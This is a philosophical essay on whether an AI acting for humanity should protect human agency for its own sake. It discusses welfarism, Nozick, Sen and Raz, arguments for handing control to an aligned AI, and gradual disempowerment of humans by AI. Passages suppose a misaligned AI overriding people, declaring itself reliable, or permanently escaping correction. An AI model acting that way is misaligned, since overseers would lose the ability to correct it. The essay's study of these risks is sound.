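# Whether an AI acting for humanity should protect human agency and presence for their own sake

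## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Much writing about the long-term future of AI concerns superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. If such a system were aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued aims its makers or humanity would endorse, it could manage an economy or plan a century ahead with fewer mistakes than any human government. People might then fare better by leaving such work to it. The question is whether they would lose anything that matters by doing so, apart from effects on how well their lives go. This is a question in the theory of value, and the answer depends on whether human choice and participation are among the things that make an outcome good.

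### The space-settlement case

Suppose an aligned superintelligence can settle the galaxy in one of two ways. Under the probe plan, it sends self-copying probes, and it picks the routes, builds the settlements and handles emergencies better than a human crew would. Humans stay on Earth, where they live long and pleasant lives. Under the crewed plan, humans argue about where to go and what to build, their decisions bind the AI, and some of them travel. Ships that carry people are heavier and slower, humans choose worse than the AI would, and some travellers die. The crewed plan therefore produces less welfare, the philosophers' word for how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

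Both plans settle space, and the case stipulates that the AI is aligned and competent. This removes the most familiar reason for keeping people involved, that they can catch the AI's errors. The dispute is about whether the crewed plan has anything in its favour once we count all the welfare in each future, including the travellers' excitement and the boredom of people on Earth who have nothing important to do. Anyone who prefers the crewed plan because idle humans would be miserable has given a welfare reason, and the AI might relieve that misery more easily some other way.

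The claim that the crewed plan has something in its favour is fairly modest. It leaves open how much welfare people should give up for that plan. Someone can think participation is valuable for its own sake and still choose the probe plan because the crewed plan would mean giving up too much welfare.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Amputation of Destiny* poses a version of the problem in which protecting human agency does not reduce welfare. It discusses Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful society whose human citizens have little to do that matters. Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer a world with the same quality of life but no Minds to take over the role of main character. (He would have humans gradually grow into Minds themselves rather than stay as they are.) Preferring that world would suggest that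 people care about something besides welfare, but only if welfare is equal in both worlds, and judging that requires first deciding what welfare is. On one leading theory, welfare consists in getting what one wants, so people who prefer the world without Minds might have higher welfare there.

### Welfare and welfarism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* follows the usual division into three theories. According to hedonists, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they actually do nothing. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is useful but not true, since people probably get more pleasure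 from their activities if they believe those activities matter apart from pleasure. For a hedonist, a convincing simulator on Earth is as good for its user as an equally enjoyable voyage.

Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The machine's user wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so the theory avoids Nozick's objection. Desire theorists still need a rule for which desires count. Parfit, in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowledge. If all desires count, the recovery made Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. Parfit's Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. In the space case, if all desires count, everybody who wants humans to reach the stars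 gains when humans do. On the Success Theory, a woman who wants to travel herself gains by travelling, but the fulfilment of a general wish that some human should go adds nothing to her welfare.

Desires also depend on what people know. In the encyclopedia's example, an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood turns down work as a cook or gardener because he has no idea what such a life would be like. People who had grown up comfortably under an AI's care might likewise choose the probe plan because they had no idea what the alternative would be like. Some desire theorists therefore consider what a person would want if fully informed.

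On an objective-list theory, some things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for people in a way that does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics find such lists elitist because the lists seem to imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. Some philosophers include autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. If they are right, part of what the crewed plan protects is already welfare, and whoever did the count should have included it.

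Welfarism is the view that welfare is the only thing that makes an outcome better or worse. If everyone fares equally well in two futures, those futures are equally good, whoever controls them. A welfarist can hold any of the theories above, and can also count the welfare of nonhuman minds, such as those an AI might create on other planets, if their lives can go well or badly. Welfarism about outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do to bring about a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have a very demanding idea of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference with their lives.

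The opposing view, value pluralism, holds that several things are worth having for their own sake and that none of them reduces to the others. A welfarist who counts autonomy among the things that make a life good for the person living it can also say that agency matters in itself. But the pluralist means that agency can make the future better even if nobody's life goes better as a result, and only this claim conflicts with welfarism.

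### Terminal, instrumental and constituent value

A terminal value, which philosophers usually call a "final value", is something people value for its own sake. An instrumental value is something they value only for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, which is perhaps good because it gives them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something is just good, which means it is valuable for its own sake.

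The same questions apply to the crewed plan. Why should the settlers vote on where to land? Someone who answers that settlers know best what they need is treating the vote as instrumental, and an AI that predicts their needs more accurately would then make it pointless. Someone who answers that the settlers should decide because it is their future, and gives no further reason, is treating the vote as a terminal value.

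A thing can also be a constituent of something valuable rather than a means to it, as a slow movement is part of a symphony and not a cause of it. An efficient planner can replace a means with any other means to the same result, but replacing a part may change what the whole is. A galaxy settled by human decision may contain the same cities as one settled by an AI and still be a different achievement. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought very valuable although the awareness alone and the object alone are worth little. Human participation might likewise be worth little by itself but a great deal as part of a civilisation's history. Moore's principle allows for that possibility, but we would still need an argument that this particular whole is worth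 more with humans in it.

People can value something for its own sake even when its value depends on outside conditions. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, showed this by separating two contrasts that are easy to confuse. The first is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means. The second is between having value in itself and getting that value from some further source. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. People who want one do not want it merely to keep warm, and would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer. Yet nobody would care about coats at all if humans did not feel the cold.

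Work on a starship could be like the coat. People may value it for its own sake, but only as long as the ship needs a crew. If so, an AI that can fly the ship alone removes that condition, and perhaps the value too. So evidence that people have always valued taking part for its own sake does not settle whether they would be right to keep valuing it.

Korsgaard's examples have critics. Tucker argues in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* that if the coat's value depends on the value of keeping warm, it derives from the value of something else and so is not final value. He would call such attachments sentimental. A human crew that people cherished only because ships once needed crews would be much like another of his examples, the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, finds a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. A man may value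 his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, neither as an end nor for its effects. Some people may similarly want humans aboard for the sake of a connection with those who first looked at the stars. Such a wish does not fit the usual choice between means and ends, but that is no reason to dismiss it as confused.

### Four meanings of a human role

People who want humans to keep a role in the future may have different things in mind. Human agency means people forming their own aims, making decisions, and having those decisions shape what happens. Self-government is agency held in common, as when a people, or humanity, decides its own course. Human presence means that humans, or successors continuous with them, exist and take part in the future, whether or not they direct it. A fourth thing is the feeling of being in charge, which may not match the facts. Agency of any kind requires that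 somebody exist, but when it comes to settling space, each of the four can occur without the others.

People can keep their individual agency even if humanity has no say in its common course. In one scenario, the AI settles the galaxy without asking anyone, no human leaves the solar system, and everybody knows it. A woman on Earth still chooses her work and raises her children as she thinks right, and a few people build private telescopes to watch the probes leave.

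Suppose humanity debates the matter for a decade and votes to send only probes, with a ban on private voyages. This is self-government, even though no human is among the settlers, a would-be traveller has lost the choice she most cared about, and a single voter among billions may feel no control. It also doesn't require people to watch over the probes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or permanently disempower humanity, separates the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they avoid losing it for good. Delegation can lower people's influence without making the loss permanent. On this analysis, the serious concern is permanently losing the means to revise what the AI does. A handover, in which people choose to give an AI lasting authority over the direction of society, therefore differs from letting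 it fly the probes.

Humans can be present in space without having any control. The AI might select ten thousand people, carry them asleep to a planet of its choosing and arrange their days when they wake. People can also disagree about what counts as presence. In Mindplex's *Cosmists and terrans in space*, the writer, who is too old to travel, regards future conscious AIs as "mind children" and would count their voyages as a way of taking part himself. On that view, even the probe plan might include humanity's descendants, provided the probes were conscious.

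Finally, the AI could build a control room on Earth whose levers connect to nothing. The operators would believe they were steering the fleet but have no control over it. Real institutions could drift towards this without any deception. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) contrasts the formal authority to intervene with the skills, information and engagement that people need to exercise it. An assembly could have full legal power over the fleet, for example, even though its members can no longer follow the plans they approve. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint about the Culture, where humans receive "cute little roles" that any Mind could perform better and almost instantly. Those roles are real, but he does not think that handing them out can give a life meaning.

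### Promoting and respecting a value

Someone convinced that agency is a terminal value still has to decide what an AI should do about it. The AI could promote agency, which means producing as much of it as possible, or respect it, which means not overriding it even when doing so would lead to more agency overall. *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit 2000) illustrates the difference with two pacifists. One refuses to commit violence, whatever the consequences. The other wants as little violence in the world as possible and might fight a war to end all wars. The two kinds of pacifist often agree in practice. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but they disagreed about the Second.

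An AI that promoted human agency might force a reluctant population off Earth if it expected the settlers' descendants to make far more free choices than the evictions overrode. An AI that respected agency would let those people stay. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), an unusual proposal to train AI systems on an invented worldview, takes the second approach. Under this proposal, the AI should treat human flourishing as a set of conditions to protect, including the exercise of free will, rather than as something to maximise.

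T. M. Scanlon has argued that promoting a value is often the wrong response to it. For example, betraying one friend to make several new ones does not show how much someone values friendship. Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, replies that someone who only promotes value can also reject such a betrayal, provided that a person's existing friendships count for more, from that person's own point of view, than future friendships or those of strangers. A designer could similarly have an AI give extra weight to the choices of people now alive. But Hurka grants that the priority is not absolute. The AI would still evict people who are reluctant to leave if this made room for enough future choosers, as settling a galaxy might well do.

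Respect has its own difficulty. If it is right for any agent to refrain from overriding people, there seems to be reason to want such restraint to be widespread, and then a single act of overriding that prevented a thousand others would look justified. Pettit concludes that those who reject promotion must hold that rightness gives each agent reasons only about its own conduct. He thinks this is a substantial drawback, though not necessarily enough to rule out their view. An AI would then have a rule about what it does to people itself, but no duty to minimise what they do to one another. The rule would forbid the AI to ship unwilling people to another star, but would not settle whether it should build slower and more dangerous ships for those who want to go.

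## The view that human agency matters only as a means to welfare

Some people who would defend the settlers' vote see it only as a tool. They think settlers who choose their own landing site will tend to live better, and that if this were false there would be nothing left to defend. On this view, agency has instrumental value and no terminal value. (Welfarists who count autonomy as part of a good life hold a different view.)

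People who hold this view draw opposite conclusions about superintelligence. Some think humans should step aside once an AI can look after their welfare better than they can. Others want humans to keep control, because nobody can be certain that the AI will do better and a mistake could be permanent. For the same reasons, they may even want an AI to treat human agency as if it were valuable for its own sake. Since both groups agree about what is good, they disagree mainly about facts, such as how well anyone could check an AI's aims in advance and what happens to people whose society no longer needs their work.

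### The case for stepping aside

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of why choice is useful, without appealing to any abstract right independent of utility. One of his several arguments for individual freedom is that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anybody else can. A society that overrules them has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true in general but wrong in the particular case. Mill concluded that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly.

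An advocate of stepping aside can accept all of this and argue as follows:

1. People's choices matter only because they tend to make lives go better.
2. They have this effect because people usually know their own good better than anyone who might choose for them.
3. A superintelligence would know people's good better than they do, and an aligned one would act on that knowledge.
4. Once such an AI exists, then, the reason for leaving choices to people lapses.

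Mill's exceptions to his principle give the argument some support. He applied the principle only to adults and allowed parents to overrule young children, so he already thought that the case for letting people choose depends on who else could decide. Adults might be to a superintelligence roughly what children are to their parents. But parents overrule children partly so that the children will grow up able to choose for themselves, whereas handing decisions to an AI would have no such endpoint unless the AI also raised human abilities towards its own.

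The step from knowing more to having authority is harder to defend. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. A superintelligence could similarly tell people what it knows and let them decide. The argument therefore needs the further premise that people would choose worse with the AI's advice than the AI would choose for them.

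That is often plausible. Smokers know what cigarettes do and smoke anyway. The plan for a million probes may be too complicated to explain to any assembly, and an emergency may leave no time to try. It is less plausible for a woman choosing a career. She can ask the AI about her prospects and weigh the answer against what she cares about, and she would probably resent being overruled.

Mill also thought that people discover good ways of living by trying them out. A superintelligence might be able to predict the results of many such experiments, but in some cases there may be nothing yet to predict. A couple who are unsure whether to have a child may have no settled preference for an AI to detect, and they might be equally glad afterwards of either decision. In that case, an AI that chose for them would not be using better knowledge of their good, because there is no fact about which option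 is better for them until they decide. For an instrumentalist, this removes one reason for taking the decision away from the couple but does not yet give a reason to leave it with them.

### Alexander's defence of handover

The essayist Scott Alexander defended handover in *Against Against Handover*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes two ideas that critics often confuse. Successionists think AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone who works on AI safety rejects this. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

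Handoverism follows easily if one thinks of government as a service. People need security, courts and roads, and if another supplier can provide them better, they have a reason to switch. The comparison holds less well for a permanent switch, because a dissatisfied customer can go back to the old supplier, whereas a government also controls the procedures by which people would replace it. An instrumentalist can admit this and still favour handover, but should want much more evidence before a permanent transfer than before a trial.

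Parekh illustrates the forms a handover could take with a slider that starts at human control today and moves through five visions: Kemalist AI, President Claude (after the AI made by the company Anthropic), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. These would leave people with very different amounts of agency. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people against force and fraud, so an AI confined to that job would take over very few of their decisions. A president normally holds office under a constitution, for a limited term. Kemalism is named after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army later removed elected governments that it thought had strayed from his principles. A Kemalist AI would presumably let people govern themselves within limits and step in when they crossed them. These differences matter even to someone who cares only about welfare,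 because they determine who could correct the AI if it went wrong.

In the critical essay *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) says Alexander seems to favour his fifth form, "God". If people build a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests simply asking it to arrange things as it sees fit. In another critical essay, *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes the condition as godlike intelligence and benevolence. So before handing over control, people must have established that the AI is extremely capable and extremely well-meaning.

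Such an AI might still leave people most of their decisions, including where to send starships, if it concluded that this made their lives go better. But people would then have agency only because the AI judged it useful, and they would lose it if that judgment changed.

Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish an AI's benevolence. She also asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy would mean afterwards. An instrumentalist has to accept only the doubt about benevolence as it stands. For an instrumentalist, a lack of consent counts against handover if it leads to resentment or conflict, or if people who were never consulted knew something that the planners did not. Still, Alexander's phrase "our own satisfaction" does not specify whose satisfaction would be enough, and the staff of one company might be satisfied long before anyone else had grounds to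 be.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a related proposal with somewhat different conditions. AIs should make most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. They should also be philosophically reflective, with values that change as they think, which keeps their builders' moral mistakes from becoming permanent. But changing values make testing harder, because a test before the handover can examine only the values an AI has at that point. People would have to trust its way of reflecting, and they might be unable to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction.

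Some AI researchers and lab leaders have spoken in similar terms, though nobody knows how common the view is. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of people working in AI safety outside the labs agree, as does a higher proportion of those with core AI safety jobs inside them. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks when she wrote, so the figure is best read as an impression from conversations.

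### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are a useful test because machines have already replaced human judgment on the road, with results we can examine. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week. According to the company's own safety comparisons, its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

If self-driving cars are safer, someone who values steering only as a way of arriving safely has a strong reason to stop steering. Some people enjoy driving, and their pleasure counts as welfare, but a private track could provide much of it. Mill's argument that people know their own interests best would not protect human drivers either, because he applied it to conduct that mainly concerns the person who chooses, and a bad driver injures other people.

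However, passengers give up less than the comparison might suggest, because they let the car choose the lane and speed but still choose the destination themselves. Handover in Alexander's fifth form would give the AI that choice as well. The safety record does not show that a machine could make it well. Researchers can measure safety by counting injuries, which everyone agrees are bad, but there is no similar count for whether a civilisation is heading in a good direction. People who disagree about welfare would disagree about how to score the AI's performance, and some of the results would take centuries to appear.

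Regulators can also withdraw permission they have given. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. So in the best real example of people benefiting from giving up control, a human regulator stayed in charge. The example supports delegating to machines that do better much more than it supports a handover that nobody could reverse.

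### Does the love of control only reflect its past usefulness?

Many people feel that a life under perfect AI management would be missing something, however pleasant it was. In laboratory experiments, people give up money to make a decision themselves. Those who would let the AI decide need to explain this attachment to making one's own decisions. They can use a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by showing where it came from.

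For most of history, people who controlled their food and shelter were more likely to survive than people who depended on others for them. Evolution and upbringing would therefore have made people prize control whether or not it had value in itself. If so, the fact that they prize it is no evidence that it has such value. Similarly, the liking for sugar helped people when food was scarce, and it persists now that it makes them ill.

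The debunker goes further than Korsgaard does with her mink coat example. She allowed that people might rightly value a thing for its own sake under certain conditions, whereas the debunker claims that control was only ever useful as a means and that people mistook it for an end.

But most of what people value has a similar history. Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), argues that debunking arguments aimed at particular moral beliefs tend to undermine the rest as well. Evolution also explains why people think pain is bad, since animals that did not avoid injury left fewer descendants. If valuing control is discredited because it evolved for its usefulness, valuing welfare seems to be discredited too, which a welfarist cannot want. Parents who learn why parental love evolved do not normally conclude that their children matter only as a means.

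A hedonist may answer that people know pain is bad by feeling it, and that they don't know the value of control in any comparable way. If she is right about pain, that is a real difference, but it helps only hedonists. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfied desires can hardly dismiss the desire for control, which is among the most widespread, because of how it arose. Even a successful debunking argument would only remove one piece of evidence that agency has terminal value, and would leave open whether it does.

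If people came to value control because those who lost it tended to suffer, that history is also a reason for caution about handing power to an AI. Defenders of doing so have to show why an AI would be different from earlier holders of unchecked power.

### How people could lose their influence step by step

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how humans could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. They argue that large institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people's work and so must keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. AI that can replace people in nearly every role would remove this dependence, and the deliberate steering would weaken with it.

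Companies need workers and pay them wages. Workers spend those wages on things they want, which gives companies a reason to make those things. If AI does the work more cheaply, a smaller share of income goes to wages. More of the spending then comes from the owners of AI systems, or from companies buying computing power and materials, and production shifts toward what they want. An economy could grow very fast in this way while ordinary people could afford less and less of what it made.

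States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who can strike, or refuse to enforce an order, have some power over their rulers even between elections. A government that collects its taxes from automated companies and relies on AI for administration and policing can safely ignore its citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many political scientists believe that rulers who need little tax from their citizens are less accountable to them. Norway, an exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens less, at least if the people who run those institutions still want to keep them.

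Culture has so far needed people to produce and pass on ideas. A way of life that badly harms those who practise it tends to lose them, and this limits how harmful a lasting culture can be. AI systems could create ideas and spread them among themselves and to people, so an idea could flourish without benefiting its human audience.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Automated companies can use their wealth to lobby for favourable laws. A state that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to protect people's incomes, and media produced by AI may persuade people that human work and human politics are outdated. Voters who wanted to correct the economy would struggle to do so, because the government would no longer depend on them and they would no longer lead public debate.

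Nobody has to intend any of this, and each AI might do exactly what its owner asks. A company that keeps human managers when its rivals have replaced theirs may go bankrupt, and a country that keeps human officers may lose a war. Competition drives this process, so having billions of AIs working for eight billion people, as Parekh hopes, instead of one or two AIs in charge would not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how likely the outcome is or how quickly it would arrive, but it shows that a good result for each user of AI need not add up to a good result for people in general.

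An aligned superintelligence of Alexander's kind would break the link that the argument relies on, because it would care about people and look after them even when it had no use for them. If its aims were slightly wrong, though, neither its goodwill nor their own usefulness would protect them. Handover therefore makes people's welfare depend entirely on alignment, whereas the present arrangement works tolerably well even when powerful people are selfish.

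### Can a peaceful loss of power be good?

A person who takes an impartial view, counting everyone's welfare equally, may reply that a group can lose power without anything bad happening. The British aristocracy once controlled most of the country's land and much of its government. Its power declined over several generations, and the Parliament Act of 1911 took away the House of Lords' power to block most legislation. Yet a duke today has better medicine than his ancestors, and everyone else gained far more than the dukes lost. Humanity's share of power could shrink in a similar way while people's lives improved. If AIs have welfare, their gains would count as well.

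Kulveit writes in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the work-automation start-up Mechanize, went from regarding humans' loss of power as very bad to regarding it as inevitable and good. Kulveit concedes that he missed many of Barnett's posts in between. He adds that in 2023 Barnett already had a model of how people might avoid this outcome, for instance by using AI for forecasting and coordination. Believing that a loss of power is inevitable does not support the claim that it is good.

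The comparison shows that a smaller share of power is not a harm in itself for anyone who cares only about welfare. But the aristocrats had advantages that humans losing power to AI might lack. They lost power to people who needed the same food and clean air, so a former duke could also live in a society run for the new rulers. They kept the protection of the law. They were also lucky to live where they did, because revolutionaries in France and Russia killed many nobles and drove others abroad. The argument therefore depends heavily on the transfer of power being peaceful, and nothing in the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe would keep it peaceful or the losers comfortable.

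The impartial case also depends on whether those who gain power can have welfare. The people who gained when the aristocracy declined certainly could. If AIs have no feelings or desires of the kind that matter for welfare, their growing power adds no welfare, and the change is good only if humans do better. If AIs do have welfare, an impartial welfarist may have to accept a future that is worse for humans than the alternative, provided the AIs gain enough. Handoverists in Alexander's sense would reject that future because they put human interests first.

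### Treating agency as if it were a terminal value

Somebody who thinks agency matters only as a means to welfare can still want an AI to treat it as an end. Mill argued similarly about virtue in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that happiness is the only ultimate end, but that people should desire virtue for its own sake because those who do will produce more happiness than those who keep calculating how to produce it. There are at least three reasons to design an AI to treat agency the same way.

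Even if human agency matters only as a means to welfare, an AI may have reason to protect it for its own sake, because the AI's makers may have failed to align it. Suppose that overriding a human decision would raise welfare by 1 unit if the AI's aims and beliefs are right, and would do 100 units of damage if they are wrong. Overriding is then worthwhile only if the chance of error is below 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. An AI could make this calculation itself, but one with mistaken aims might well count the damage as a benefit. If it also gives human decisions a weight that does not depend on its estimate of welfare, it will sometimes hold back when that estimate is wrong. Both the estimate and the weight would have to fail before it did serious harm. The protection is imperfect, because the same designers could get both wrong.

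Moral uncertainty gives another reason to protect agency. A person may be 90 percent confident that only welfare matters and still allow a 10 percent chance that agency matters for its own sake. Suppose that keeping a human role would reduce welfare by 3 units but protect something worth 50 units if agency does matter for its own sake. The expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 3, or 2 units, so she should keep the role. If the welfare loss were above 5 units, she should give it up. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this general approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) for cases where the rival theories allow such comparisons. It is doubtful that they do here, since there is no agreed way to measure a loss of agency in units of welfare, and the answer depends almost entirely on the numbers chosen.

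It is also worth giving up something to keep the choice open, because people who keep control can still hand it over later, while a permanent handover cannot be reversed. How much to give up depends on whether people would learn anything by waiting and could still act on it. An assembly that can no longer follow the fleet's plans, for example, has little ability to act on what it learns. But in the meantime, people will die of diseases that the AI could have cured, and human governments can make irreversible mistakes of their own, such as a nuclear war.

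This kind of safeguard can also be abused. With the power to correct a good AI, people could also misdirect it, and a majority might use that power against a minority. If the AI blocks such uses, it is deciding which human decisions count. Designers would have to choose how far it may go in blocking them, and each exception to human control gives a mistaken AI another opportunity to overrule people for what it takes to be their own good.

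It is also hard to say when the safeguard should end. Its justification weakens as evidence of the AI's reliability grows, and someone who cares only about welfare should eventually want to drop it. An unreliable AI could declare itself reliable if the decision were left to the AI, but if the AI can never stop protecting human agency, people may go on giving up benefits for a precaution they no longer need. A compromise would let people release the AI from the rule one area at a time, and reverse those decisions later.

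In the space-settlement case, the safeguard argument supports a human veto over the fleet and enough trained people on Earth to use it well. It gives almost no reason to send a crew, unless people on board could notice or repair something that people on Earth could not. The case assumes that the AI is aligned and competent, so even the veto is useful only while people remain unsure that this is true.

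## The view that acting for oneself is good in itself

Once people could be sure that an AI was reliable, a welfarist would have little reason left to keep humans in charge. Some philosophers think one reason would remain, because a person who decides and acts for herself has something she would lack if she were given the same results. They disagree about what this is, and whether it makes her life go better or is valuable in some other way. They are writing about individual lives, such as that of a traveller who picks her own route, and not about the direction humanity takes as a whole.

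### The experience machine

Discussions of this view usually start with *The Experience Machine*, a short passage in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists stimulate a woman's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. Inside, she believes it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so she is not abandoning anybody who needs her. Nozick asks whether she should plug in for life.

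Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine for three reasons, and the wish to actually do things was only the first. People also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has long been in the machine's tank is brave or kind. Finally, the machine would limit them to a world no deeper than what people can construct.

If the intuition is sound, hedonism is false, because two lives can feel the same from the inside and differ in value. The case is weaker evidence about agency, because the machine takes away several things at once. Its user stops acting, but she also loses her true beliefs and her real friends, so someone might refuse only because she hates being deceived. Fred Feldman suggests in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) that different readers may find different arguments in Nozick's passage, as if it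 were a Rorschach test. Ben Bramble, in *Experience Machine* (2016), thinks it is a mistake to treat Nozick's list of missing goods as the argument itself. Nozick's wording supports Bramble, since Nozick says people learn that something besides experience matters by noticing that they would not use the machine. The argument then depends heavily on how firm that refusal is and why people make it, which psychologists have since tried to test.

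Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which is much closer to an aligned superintelligence. It produces in the real world any result that its user would have produced. If she would have founded a town on another planet, the machine creates the town, with real inhabitants, and nobody has deceived her. The probe plan is roughly a result machine for the whole species, except that the AI's results would be better than people's own. Nozick did not argue at length against using a result machine, but he wrote that the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us", and that perhaps people desire to live their lives themselves, with "live" understood as an active verb.

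The result machine is much more tempting than the tank. A father with a sick child would use it at once, and he would be wrong not to. But a woman who had always wanted to write a novel might feel that the finished manuscript had nothing to do with her. Achieving an aim oneself seems to matter a lot for some aims and hardly for others, so a defender of agency has to explain the difference.

In *The examined life*, Nozick (1989) argues that inner experiences matter, since nobody would plug into an anaesthetising machine either. He adds that people also want to explore the world, respond to it and change it, and want their choices to be real. This is more than contact with reality, which a well-informed spectator on Earth could have while watching the probes leave.

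### Sen on well-being and agency

The novelist wants something for her own life, but people also work for things that do them no good. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen therefore distinguishes two perspectives on a person, her well-being and her agency, and holds that neither can subsume the other. Her agency covers her success in whatever goals she thinks important, including goals unrelated to how her own life goes.

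Each perspective has its own kind of freedom. A person's well-being freedom is her opportunity to achieve welfare, and her agency freedom is her opportunity to bring about the things she values. In *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, a paper on how to measure Sen's idea, Alkire (2008) gives the example of someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter and comes home tired and anxious. Suppose an evening at home would give her 8 units of welfare, while the shelter gives her 5, including 2 from the pleasure of seeing people safe. By volunteering, she achieves what she set out to do but has less welfare than if she had stayed home.

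Now suppose that the city opens a bus line without which she could not reach the shelter. Her well-being freedom is about the same as before, since she can still stay at home. Her agency freedom has grown, and because she uses it, her welfare falls from 8 to 5. An adviser who cared only about her welfare would want the bus line closed. (An impartial welfarist would also count the welfare of the people in the shelter, and might well want it kept open.)

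In his lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If relieving other people's misery leaves the helper better off on balance, sympathy is enough to explain why she might help. The volunteer ends up 3 units worse off despite her pleasure at the shelter, so her help is a case of commitment rather than disguised self-interest.

If an AI takes over the shelter and houses everybody, her goal that people should have beds is fully achieved. In the later book *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen separated the success of a person's goals from their success through her own efforts, and the AI has provided only the first. She has lost something only if she also wanted to be the one who helped, and even then she would have her priorities wrong if she were sorry that nobody needed a bed any more.

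Sen makes a related distinction between control and effective power. A person has control if she makes the choices and carries out the procedure herself. She has effective power if things turn out as she would have chosen, and because she would have chosen it. An unconscious patient whose doctors follow her known wishes has effective power without control. A sufficiently attentive AI might put everyone in that position all the time. But people already rely on effective power for much of what they care about. As Alkire reports, Sen thought that in an interdependent society people cannot exercise many of their liberties separately. No individual controls whether the air in her city is clean, and hardly anyone minds as long as it is. Losing control matters more where a person could have had it, as with her career or her choice of friends.

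### Authorship and achievement

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives one of the best-known accounts of why control over one's own life matters. Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life. Autonomy in this sense requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

Two of Raz's examples show what counts as an adequate range of options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can choose only such things as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither is the author of their own life, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all forced. Life under an AI could be far more comfortable than life in the pit and still leave people only trivial choices. But the first settlers on a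 hostile planet would be more like the hunted woman, so on Raz's account an AI that kept their air breathable would increase their autonomy by giving them more room to shape their lives.

An AI that left every option open but manipulated people with well-timed suggestions would violate the condition of independence, even if they were pleased with the outcome.

Raz also thought that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things. This seems to allow an AI to take away people's bad options. Raz mostly opposed using coercion to do this, partly because threats and prison close off good options along with bad ones. A superintelligence might be precise enough to remove only the bad ones. If so, this reason for restraint would be weaker against it than against a government, but Raz's objection to manipulation would still apply.

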